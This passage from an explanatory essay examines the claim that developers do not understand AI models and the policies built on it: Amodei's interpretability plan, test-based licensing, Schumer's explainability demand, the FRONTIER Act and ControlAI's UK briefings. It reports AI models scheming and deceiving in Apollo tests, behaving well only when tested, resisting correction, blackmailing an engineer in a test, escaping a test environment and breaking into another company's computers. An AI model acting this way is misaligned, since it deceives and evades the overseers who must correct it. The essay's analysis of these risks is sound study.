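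On safety, Potts largely agreed with the sceptics. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knows, OpenAI noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it without finding any mechanism responsible. Potts wrote that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment for when those tests start to fail. This case for interpretability research is much more modest than Amodei's, but it would still justify funding the work.

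### Licensing models by testing them

Konrad and colleagues raise a different objection. They agree that looking inside models produces useful evidence, but they call treating that evidence as the decisive condition for deploying a model the "open-box fallacy". Hospitals let surgeons operate without any theory of how a surgeon's mind works, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, and licences that authorities can revoke.

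Legislators have treated dangerous machines in a similar way. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how exploding boilers on steamboats led the US Congress to pass the Steamboat Act of 1852. The Act brought in new safety devices and procedures, reformed the engineering profession on the western rivers and created an inspection service.

Konrad and colleagues also argue that understanding a fault does not necessarily fix it. In one clinical study, researchers were 53 percentage points better at detecting signs of a hazard in a model's internal activity than the model was at responding to the hazard in its answers.

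They would license particular uses of a model, because its abilities can vary a lot between similar tasks. In one experiment, management consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. For each use, an evaluator would check six things:

- whether the use stays within a defined domain
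- whether somebody independent can check the outputs
- whether anyone monitors the system after release
- whether a named party is responsible for it
- whether the people it affects can appeal
- whether there is a procedure for withdrawing it

Each gets a 1 or a 0, and the overall score is the lowest of these. A diagnostic system with five 1s and a 0 for monitoring would score 0, so the hospital could not use it, even though its average would be 0.83. Many existing products might fail. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 medical AI devices approved in the United States that found only 62 (9%) had documents containing a forward-looking study of the device's performance after release. So the institutions that are supposed to make understanding unnecessary are often missing too.

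Amodei did not commit the fallacy in his legal proposals, since he opposed making scans compulsory. He did expect scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models, and the possibility of deception gives him a good reason. A licence based on tests is useful only if the system behaves in use as it did during the tests. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They object only to making it a universal requirement.

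They thus concede much of Amodei's point about the most advanced models. Their scheme works best for something like a diagnostic system, because doctors can compare its advice with what later happens to patients. It offers less protection against a highly autonomous system that could do irreversible damage before anyone withdrew its licence.

### The deadline

In January 2026 Amodei wrote about AI risk again in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios reports that he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, meaning machines that can work on their own and have the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in many fields. Fortune (2026) also reports his prediction that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, and suggests that this may be his most explicit forecast of it. But he said that continued exponential progress was "not certain".

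These dates create a problem for his plan. If he is right, such AI will exist by about January 2028. In April 2025 he estimated that a reliable MRI would take at least five years, which means April 2030 at the earliest. He hoped that export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend some of it on interpretability. Even if they spent the full two years on it, the MRI would arrive a few months too late.

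AI systems might speed up the research, and Amodei never claimed that the MRI had to be perfect to help. But his argument now depends heavily on Anthropic's nearer goal of detecting most problems by 2027. Hubinger's remark in September 2026 about the difficulty of auditing suggests that the company was still some way from that goal.

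## Official texts that start from the claim

Amodei wanted governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, but not to tell them how to look inside their models. Others who also started from the claim that nobody understands the models have proposed different policies. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer argued that the law should make companies explain their systems' answers. In 2025 the White House ordered research. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would have outsiders check how companies manage the risks, whether or not anyone can explain the models.

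### Schumer's demand for explanations

On 21 June 2023 Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented his SAFE Innovation Framework for AI legislation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (mainly those of democracy) and explainability. He thought explainability might be the most important of the four. In the CSIS transcript (2023), he said that "even the experts don't always know" why AI systems give the answers they do, and that "it's often a black box". The line in the prepared text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, is "It's a black box", so he seems to have softened it as he spoke.

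Schumer's version of the claim was careful because, like Pichai on *60 Minutes* two months earlier, he was talking about particular answers. But his proposal was ambitious. He wanted Congress to require companies to tell users, "in simple and understandable terms", why a system had produced an answer and where the answer came from. He mentioned the source of a sentence, a paragraph or an idea, so he clearly had chatbots in mind as well as systems that make official decisions.

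Schumer did not want companies to reveal their algorithms, which he considered valuable intellectual property, and he said the average person did not need to know the inner workings. But he had just said that the experts often did not know the reasons for an answer, and a law cannot make companies disclose reasons they have not found. His compromise would be sensible if companies knew the reasons for each answer and were keeping them secret.

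Time illustrated the demand with a bail decision, an example Schumer had not used. If an AI system helps decide whether someone stays in jail, that person seems to deserve an explanation. A court could give one if the system were simple enough. Suppose the system adds 2 points for each missed court date and 1 point for each pending charge, and recommends jail at 4 points or more. A defendant with two missed dates and one pending charge scores 5. The court can state the whole reason in a sentence, and can add that one fewer missed date would have lowered the score to 3. The defendant can then check the record and challenge any mistake.

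Real systems are usually more complicated than this, and Time reported that the tools for explaining them often disagree. One tool might attribute a loan rejection to the applicant's credit rating, while another gives more weight to income. Even so, many researchers were fairly hopeful about explaining the simpler systems that courts, hospitals and employers already used.

They were much less hopeful about large language models. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Time that there were gaps between what policymakers thought possible and "the technical realities". Sara Hooker, who ran the non-profit research lab of the AI company Cohere, said that trying to explain neural networks with the available tools was like "tea leaf reading".

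A company could have formally met Schumer's demand by having its chatbot explain itself, but an experiment described in Time shows why that would not have been enough. Researchers told two language models that a Christian and a Muslim had both fled the scene of a bombing, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to answer "Muslim" instead of "Unknown", and their explanations did not mention social bias. A user would have received a reason in simple and understandable terms, but not the real one. Claude's later account of carrying the 1 was a harmless example of the same problem.

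The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected to the whole idea. In *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*, it argued that nobody can make algorithms "perfectly explainable" and that requiring this before a product's launch would cause expensive delays. This is partly unfair, because Schumer had asked for simple explanations, not perfect ones. R Street also joined two separate remarks from his speech, so that he appeared to call explainability a thorny problem because companies would have to reveal their intellectual property. The reason he gave was that the experts often did not know the answer.

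The practical objection still holds. If an explanation has to be true, no company could have supplied one for every chatbot answer in 2023, and none can today. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers still needed hours to trace how a model processed one short prompt.

Hooker expected that a legal duty to explain would either stifle innovation or go largely unenforced, as she thought had happened with Europe's data privacy law. But Time also raised the more hopeful possibility that companies would find a technical solution. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress should demand explanations and leave developers to work out how to provide them.

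Congress never imposed the duty, so nobody found out who was right. Schumer had said that legislation would take "months", and he planned a series of expert forums for that autumn, including one on explainability and one on doomsday scenarios. In his statement for the doomsday forum, Casado said that the industry had solved the black box problem. If he had been right, companies could have met Schumer's demand immediately.

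In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a policy roadmap that left Senate committees to write the bills. R Street had said in 2023 that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law in the near term, and Congress did not pass one. Schumer's party lost its Senate majority in November 2024, and he lost the power to set the chamber's agenda.

### Researchers ask the White House for help

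President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and ordered a new plan to keep the United States ahead. In March, four interpretability and alignment researchers sent the government their suggestions. Their paper, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), described present AI systems as "black boxes" and argued that this made many ambitious products impossible. Its title adopted the administration's goal. The researchers presented ignorance about AI as a threat to American leadership, whereas Schumer had treated it as a problem for users.

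They compared interpretability to biochemistry, writing that the leading drug companies do not "guess new medicines" but rely on a detailed understanding of genes and chemistry. The history of aspirin and lithium weakens this comparison. The researchers' better example was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Researchers including McGrath, who used to work at Google DeepMind, had extracted new chess concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. So people can sometimes learn from a more capable machine by studying its insides.

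Bau and colleagues went well beyond this evidence when they wrote that, with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". Nobody has those tools yet. Bowman and others doubt that a complete explanation of a large model could ever be short enough for a person to follow, and evidence from a few chess concepts does not settle whether they are right.

The researchers also used "black box" in two senses, first for systems that nobody understands and later for the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Most of their proposals concerned this lack of outside access. They pointed out that research on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had released such models earlier, but outsiders could not study their internal activity.

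Their solution was the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets outsiders study a model without copying it. A researcher sends a program to the computers that hold the model. The program runs alongside the model and can read or change its internal activity. The owner keeps the weights and limits how much the researcher can download. This would avoid one of the main dangers of publishing weights, which is that nobody can take them back. NDIF wouldn't be enough to make a model understandable, but it would allow many more people to study it.

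The researchers made three requests:

- steady funding for interpretability projects such as NDIF
- a working group on interpretability and control at the government's standards agency, NIST
- government computers set aside for interpretability research

Some of them stood to benefit. David Bau directs NDIF, Tom McGrath co-founded the interpretability company Goodfire, and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, which audits AI systems for companies and governments. The fourth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, leads a research group on AI alignment at MIT. They disclosed these positions in the document, and it is normal for researchers to seek funding for their own field. Still, they were telling the government that interpretability was "achievable and essential" when their own work depended on others believing it.

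### The AI Action Plan

In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House gave one of the most precise official versions of the claim. It wrote that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood", and that although technologists know how large language models work "at a high level", they often cannot explain a specific output.

This acknowledges what the builders do know, as Hinton did on television, and names something they don't. It also contradicts what Andreessen Horowitz told the previous president 20 months earlier. The Trump administration had no obvious political reason to exaggerate the problem, since it shared the firm's dislike of regulation and the plan's first proposals are about removing "red tape".

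The White House reasoned that people who cannot explain a system's outputs may find it hard to predict its behaviour, which makes it harder to use AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The first step is plausible but not certain. Developers can predict some behaviour without knowing the mechanism, as the letter-counting experiment with GPT-4 showed, but their predictions are much less reliable in situations that nobody has tested, which are common in war.

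Ignorance was therefore a reason to do research so that the government could use AI more, and not a reason to restrict companies. The plan recommended three actions:

- a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA
- priority for these subjects in the next national research strategy
- a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security, among other things

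Bau and colleagues got part of what they wanted. In its plan, the White House backed interpretability research and involved the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It did not mention NDIF or promise the working group. The plan cites no source for its passage on interpretability, and Amodei's essay had also appeared in the meantime, so we can't tell from the text how much the researchers influenced it.

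The first recommendation led to AI Forge, a programme run by DARPA (2026) and the NSF in collaboration with CAISI. Universities and AI companies work together on problems that matter for national security, which DARPA told universities it had defined at a workshop with eight leading AI companies. AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* says interpretability researchers should look for ways to "detect emerging failures early enough to act", establish their causes and work out how to correct them. These goals are closer to Nanda's "pragmatic" approach than to the goal of a complete account of how a model works.

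The programme has started slowly. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a post on a commercial blog about grants, dates the announcement to 1 June 2026, more than ten months after the plan. Griffin reports 15 research challenges and payments of $750,000 to $3 million per project. If these figures are right, funding one project per challenge at the maximum amount would cost $45 million, a small fraction of the billions that companies spend on building AI. In late August, AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results.

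### Prediction without a recommendation

The International AI Safety Report 2026 instead describes new capabilities and behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". This keeps the reference to developers that makes the public claim so striking, but it is about prediction rather than inner workings. The work of Lourie and colleagues supports the report's statement, and "often" allows for the things that developers forecast accurately.

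The wording matters because the report summarises evidence for many governments and does not recommend policies. A government could use the sentence to argue for research, compulsory testing or a pause. The sentence gives less support to requiring companies to explain individual answers, because a company might be able to explain some of what its current model does even if it can't predict what its next one will be able to do.

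### The FRONTIER Act

Three years after Schumer's speech, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill does not require explanations or mention interpretability. It defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, but it does not require anyone to know what any weight does.

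Companies would have different duties depending on their size, and the larger ones would also have to meet the requirements for the smaller ones.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours |
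| Large frontier | Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

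The bill depends little on explanation, as its rules on incidents show. A developer would have to give the date of an incident and say why it counts as serious and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The bill itself does not require the developer to say why the model acted as it did, though the government could ask for more by regulation.

Under the House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order could ordinarily last up to about 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Konrad and colleagues also want authorities to rely on monitoring and the power to withdraw permission, but they would license each use of a model separately. The House bill concentrates on how a developer manages catastrophic risks across all its most advanced models.

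In the statements collected in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors talk about the growing power of AI, the need for a single national standard and, in one case, a system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. They did not base their case on the claim that nobody understands these models.

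Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped devise the idea of licensed verifiers, did rely on the claim. Hadfield supported an earlier draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (June 2026), writing that the most powerful models "remain mysterious". Hadfield argued that people can learn a great deal by trying to make a model misbehave, but "still can't say when we've tested enough" to call it safe. In Hadfield's view, government officials could not simply run the necessary tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". Hadfield expected a market for licensed verifiers to attract the money and talent to develop the tests.

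This is a more honest starting point than Schumer's, but the House bill would require judgements that may be just as hard to make as the explanations he wanted, which nobody knew how to produce. The bill counts a model's risks as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh them, taking probability into account. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Leaving aside whether anyone can put a price on such a disaster, the model would pass if the chance of it were below 5%. A verifier would need to know whether the chance was nearer 1% or 10%, and no existing test can reliably determine that.

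The licensing rules make this harder. The government could license a verifier only if it found every part of the verifier's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the standard. A strict official might conclude that no plan was good enough. The largest developers' duty to hire a verifier would then never begin, because it starts no sooner than a year after the first suitable verifier is licensed. A lenient official might license verifiers whose tests could not support their conclusions. The yearly audits would go ahead in either case, but they mainly check whether a company has followed its own plan.

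The bill has some advantages over a simple requirement to test models from the outside. Verifiers would have access to a company's systems and staff, and to any other information they reasonably needed. Only teams with this kind of access found the planted objective in Anthropic's auditing experiment. Verifiers could also use interpretability tools as they improve. Fathom, which developed the idea with Hadfield, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute".

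Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by the autumn. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction (LegiScan 2026, *US HB9925*). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

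### Why the same premise led to different policies

Developers cannot fully explain their models, but no particular government policy follows from that alone. Schumer also believed that people are owed reasons, and that companies would find a way to give them if Congress insisted. The White House wanted the armed forces to use more AI and expected research to make that possible. Hadfield thinks tests will improve if developers have to pay for them. Campaigners in Britain also believe that more powerful AI could be catastrophic, and have asked for binding rules.

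The three American policies also depend to different degrees on how soon researchers make progress. A duty to explain every answer would have put companies in breach from the first day. A research programme can go on for years without success and without anyone breaking the law, but it protects nobody in the meantime. Outside verification could begin while models are still poorly understood, provided that verifiers admit what they cannot judge. The House bill would require every assessment to describe any limits on the verifier's ability to do the job.

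## Telling British lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built"

While American officials were putting the claim into speeches and plans, ControlAI was explaining it to British lawmakers. The London non-profit campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds. Leticia García Martínez, an economist by training, leads its work with Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. MPs made up 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

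García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for basic tasks such as drafting a speech, and one staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones".

### The pitch

Briefings lasted about 45 minutes and began with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. García Martínez would hand over the list of signatories, which includes Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because few people will believe a stranger who tells them that AI might kill everyone. García Martínez would then explain what worried the signatories, using the phrase "AI is grown, not built".

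The phrase comes from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and others. García Martínez uses the phrase to contrast AI with ordinary software, which engineers write line by line.

Telling lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built" was meant to correct the belief that engineers must have programmed everything an AI system does. García Martínez found parliamentarians "very surprised" to learn that nobody had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down. The mistake matters for policy because a legislator who makes it will probably think that a company can fix a dangerous model by finding and deleting the bad code.

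"Grown, not built" is a good short description of training, and it conveys a fact that many people don't know. But it leaves out how much developers decide, and a company may be responsible for a model's bad behavior even if no employee wrote it into the code.

García Martínez also goes too far in saying that unprogrammed deception is "a consequence of" experts not knowing how to prevent it. A behaviour that nobody programmed may still be preventable, just as engineers know how to stop a bridge rusting even though nobody designs it to rust.

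The rest of the pitch had little to do with how models are made. García Martínez pointed out that companies were building agents that act on their own, cited tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research in which models had schemed against their developers, and showed lawmakers opinion polls and recent newspaper articles. Many asked to keep the articles. The pitch also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

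### Three per cent

To show that even the people who build AI admit their ignorance, García Martínez quoted Amodei: "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work." The quotation is accurate and comes from *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, a podcast interview published in June 2024 by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

Amodei had been talking enthusiastically about interpretability when the interviewer asked whether it would solve the problem that nobody knows how advanced models work. He replied that he "wouldn't say solve", because the field was at an early stage, and then gave the figure. He added that progress was fast and that he was optimistic, though not necessarily about understanding models "fully down to the last detail". When the interviewer asked whether understanding was growing faster than the models' complexity, Amodei called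 this "a great question" and said Anthropic was contending with it.

He did not say what the 3% was a percentage of. He went on to say that he thought researchers had found only a small fraction of features, and the feature counts in his 2025 essay also come to about 3%. If he already had this measure in mind in 2024, which is a guess, then 3% was the share of a model's concepts that researchers had found. He said in the same answer that they still did not understand how these concepts interact to produce behaviour. The 3% may therefore have overstated how much they understood, so ControlAI was not exaggerating their ignorance.

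The figure sounds like a measurement, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, soon repeated the figure without its "maybe". He told the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive "admits that we understand only 3% of how current systems work", and that AI systems "are grown through processes their creators cannot interpret". He also spoke approvingly of ControlAI's campaign in the same speech (transcript republished on Parallel Parliament, 2026), so he may well have taken both points from its material. Amodei's remark was by then 19 months old and predated both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Anthropic's study of it.

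García Martínez advises campaigners to give lawmakers simple points that they can repeat to colleagues and constituents in their own words. The advice seems to have worked, but people who repeat a point in their own words tend to drop the qualifications, as the newspapers did with Pichai's and Altman's remarks.

In a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, the Labour MP Sarah Russell noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery and said that one problem with AI was that "we do not fully understand the models". That claim is accurate and doesn't need a percentage. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), she was particularly concerned that people were putting AI into military hardware without fully understanding it. She said nobody had to be a "catastrophist or conspiracy theorist" to worry about this. Another campaign group, PauseAI, had also sent MPs a briefing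 for the debate.

### Counting signatures

ControlAI asked the people it briefed to sign a campaign statement. Staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. By February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says that about half of the UK lawmakers the organisation briefs go on to support the campaign.

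In 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns and judged it "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" they had found. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May, 93 of whom sat at Westminster. The comparison is not fully independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed all this and asked for criticism.

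Four of the eight are hard to compare with ControlAI. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups over 40 years, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a faction of Conservative MPs with no staff. A fifth, the Conservative Environment Network, recruited within a single party for 15 years. The other three are closer comparisons. The last column shows the average number of signatures per month.

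| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 9.8 |

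ControlAI does well in this comparison, especially since its subject was new to most lawmakers and it started without contacts in Parliament. The Big Ask was faster, but it had far more staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little.

ControlAI's recruitment looks less impressive when counted in other ways. Its Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two Houses, so it had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in 12. The comparison also counts from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September, ControlAI gained about six supporters a month. Zero Hour, with only one or two people working on Parliament, gained roughly two to four signatures a month per person, compared with ControlAI's 2.6.

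These figures don't show how much "grown, not built" contributed. The campaign statement doesn't mention how AI works, so a lawmaker could sign it while believing that developers fully understand their models. The statement cites the experts' warning about extinction, says that specialised AI brings benefits while superintelligence would endanger security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

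The lawmakers who signed had also seen the list of famous names, the polls and the newspaper articles, any of which might have persuaded them. They were also not a random sample, because they had agreed to a meeting about the dangers of AI.

The rise in the success rate also suggests other causes. If a third of the first 70 people signed, and nearly half of all 160 or so eventually did, about 60% of the later ones must have. "Grown, not built" was already part of the pitch in May 2025, so it can't easily explain the improvement. García Martínez has a more plausible explanation. After the first 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began to introduce their colleagues, and signing looked less risky. More constituents wrote to their MPs, though lgonza attributes only about 5 to 10 signatures directly to these emails. Sexualised deepfakes also made the harms of AI harder to ignore.

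An experiment could separate these causes. ControlAI could leave the explanation of training out of half of its briefings, chosen at random, and compare how many people in each group sign. A week later, it could ask both groups whether companies can simply reprogram a dangerous model. That would test whether the explanation corrects this mistaken belief, which it might do even if it wins no extra signatures.

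### From a statement to a bill

The campaign's statement calls for regulation, but ControlAI now argues for a ban on superintelligence, which it says "cannot be developed safely or controllably". In March 2026 its supporter Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a separate bill to prohibit superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

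More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government did not think the bill was the right approach. Burnham did warn on 30 November that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026). ControlAI may have helped make it normal for a prime minister to say that, but by then politicians had plenty of other reasons to be concerned about AI.

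### Does "grown" imply "out of control"?

"Grown, not built" is also the first step of an argument. García Martínez uses it to prepare lawmakers for the idea that humans could lose control of AI. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training produces a model's behaviour, and nobody programs it line by line.
2. Developers do not understand the procedure that results.
3. They therefore cannot be sure what goals a model has.
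4. Companies are making models more capable and more independent.
5. A capable enough model with the wrong goals would resist correction.
6. Humans may therefore lose control of AI.

The first two statements are well supported, but the second does not follow from the first. Researchers trained the small network that does clock arithmetic, and they now understand it. Developers do not currently understand large models, but that could change with more research.

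Not knowing a model's goals is no reason to think they are bad, which leaves a gap in the argument. Someone who adopts a shelter dog knows nothing about the wiring of its brain, but this isn't evidence that the dog bites. Ignorance supports the word "may" in the conclusion, but banning a technology that might cure diseases requires more than the mere possibility of disaster.

The new owner can also learn a lot about the dog by watching how it behaves around children and other dogs. Developers can likewise test a model's behaviour without understanding its mechanism. García Martínez's own comparison with medicines depends on this, since a drug company must put a new drug through several phases of trials but may not know exactly how the drug works.

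### Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply the missing step in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An early chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and they then argue that developers do not get what they train for. Training rewards a model for its behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose developers reward a model for true answers, and human checkers decide which answers are true. A model aimed at telling the truth and a model aimed at pleasing the checkers will give the same answers whenever the checkers are right, so training on those questions cannot separate them. On questions where the checkers are wrong, training will favour the second model.

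The book's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, and one result was a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nourishing food. Humans later invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without providing the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue similarly strange versions of what its developers rewarded. They think it would have little use for humans and could overpower them.

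This argument is more complete than the one in the briefings, because it gives a reason to expect bad goals. Ignorance explains only why developers would fail to notice and correct them. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It repeats Yudkowsky's earlier point that understanding would not be enough, since reading an AI's mind "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking". Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be. They still support the research, and once told a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way to do so.

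So even the best-known advocates of this argument do not think AI is dangerous simply because nobody understands it. A poorly understood AI could turn out to be harmless, and AI could still be dangerous if people understood it well.

Their extra step is disputable. The example of the checkers shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not that it usually will. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Evolution could not foresee artificial sweeteners or inspect human desires, while developers can think of cases where two goals would lead to different behavior, add them to the training data and train the model again. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which might make their goals less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They would reply that developers can correct only the differences they think of, and that a model can learn to imitate human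 values without sharing them.

### Can testing take the place of understanding?

The British government relies mainly on testing. In the January debate, Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, said that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 models for harmful capabilities and that this was "the best way to proceed". Lord Tarassenko pointed out that the institute depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies. Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, rather than what it will do when left alone.

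Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, had raised a more basic doubt in December. He said that ordinary software testing compares the output with an expected result, and that this cannot work for AI because the same question may get different answers. This is a smaller problem than he suggested, because testers can ask the same question many times, just as researchers test a drug on many patients because their responses vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every 1,000 attempts, testers who ask it 3,000 times have about a 95% chance of seeing one. But they would learn only about that question and others like it.

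Supporters of the argument have better replies, such as the familiar worry that a model may recognise a test and behave well only during it.

A second reply is that nobody can safely run the most important test. Developers want to know what an AI would do if it were able to overpower humanity, but they can observe this only by giving it the chance. Every earlier test involves an AI too weak to succeed, and such an AI has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach to repair after launch. The comparison is good if AI becomes that powerful quickly. If its abilities grow more gradually, developers will have more chances to catch bad goals in systems that can do only limited damage.

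Testing has also provided some of the best evidence for the supporters' side. Apollo's researchers watched how models behaved and found that they could scheme, without needing to understand the mechanism. In many of their tests they had told the model to pursue a particular goal and then given it a reason to deceive people, so the results are better evidence of ability than of inclination. Still, they are evidence about how models behave, which the argument had lacked when it moved from people's ignorance of how models work to the claim that models would have bad goals.

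A third reply concerns the burden of proof. García Martínez argues that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must show that their products are safe, without waiting for critics to prove them dangerous. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run, 87% of British respondents wanted the same rule for AI. Lord Strasburger told the Lords that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be "unthinkable" in aviation. On this view, developers' ignorance of how their models work matters because it prevents them from giving the assurance of safety that other industries must give.

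This avoids the gap in the argument, because it does not assume that a model's goals are bad. It is a good case for requiring strong evidence of safety, from tests, interpretability or both, before a company releases a very powerful system. It does not settle whether a ban would work. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and the Conservative Lord Markham worried that a unilateral one would let North Korea build such a system first. The case for a ban also relies on a forecast that no developer will be able to produce the evidence in the foreseeable future, which does not follow from the fact that today's models are grown.

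## Two incidents explained by "we do not know why"

ControlAI used developers' ignorance to argue that future AI systems might do harm. Journalists and politicians have also used it to explain things that AI models have already done. In 2025 Axios reported that Anthropic did not know why Claude had threatened to blackmail an engineer during a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, Axios and Senator Bernie Sanders again pointed out that the people who build AI do not fully understand it. Such statements can inform the public, but they can also help a company by suggesting that nobody could have known better.

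### Blackmail in a fictional office

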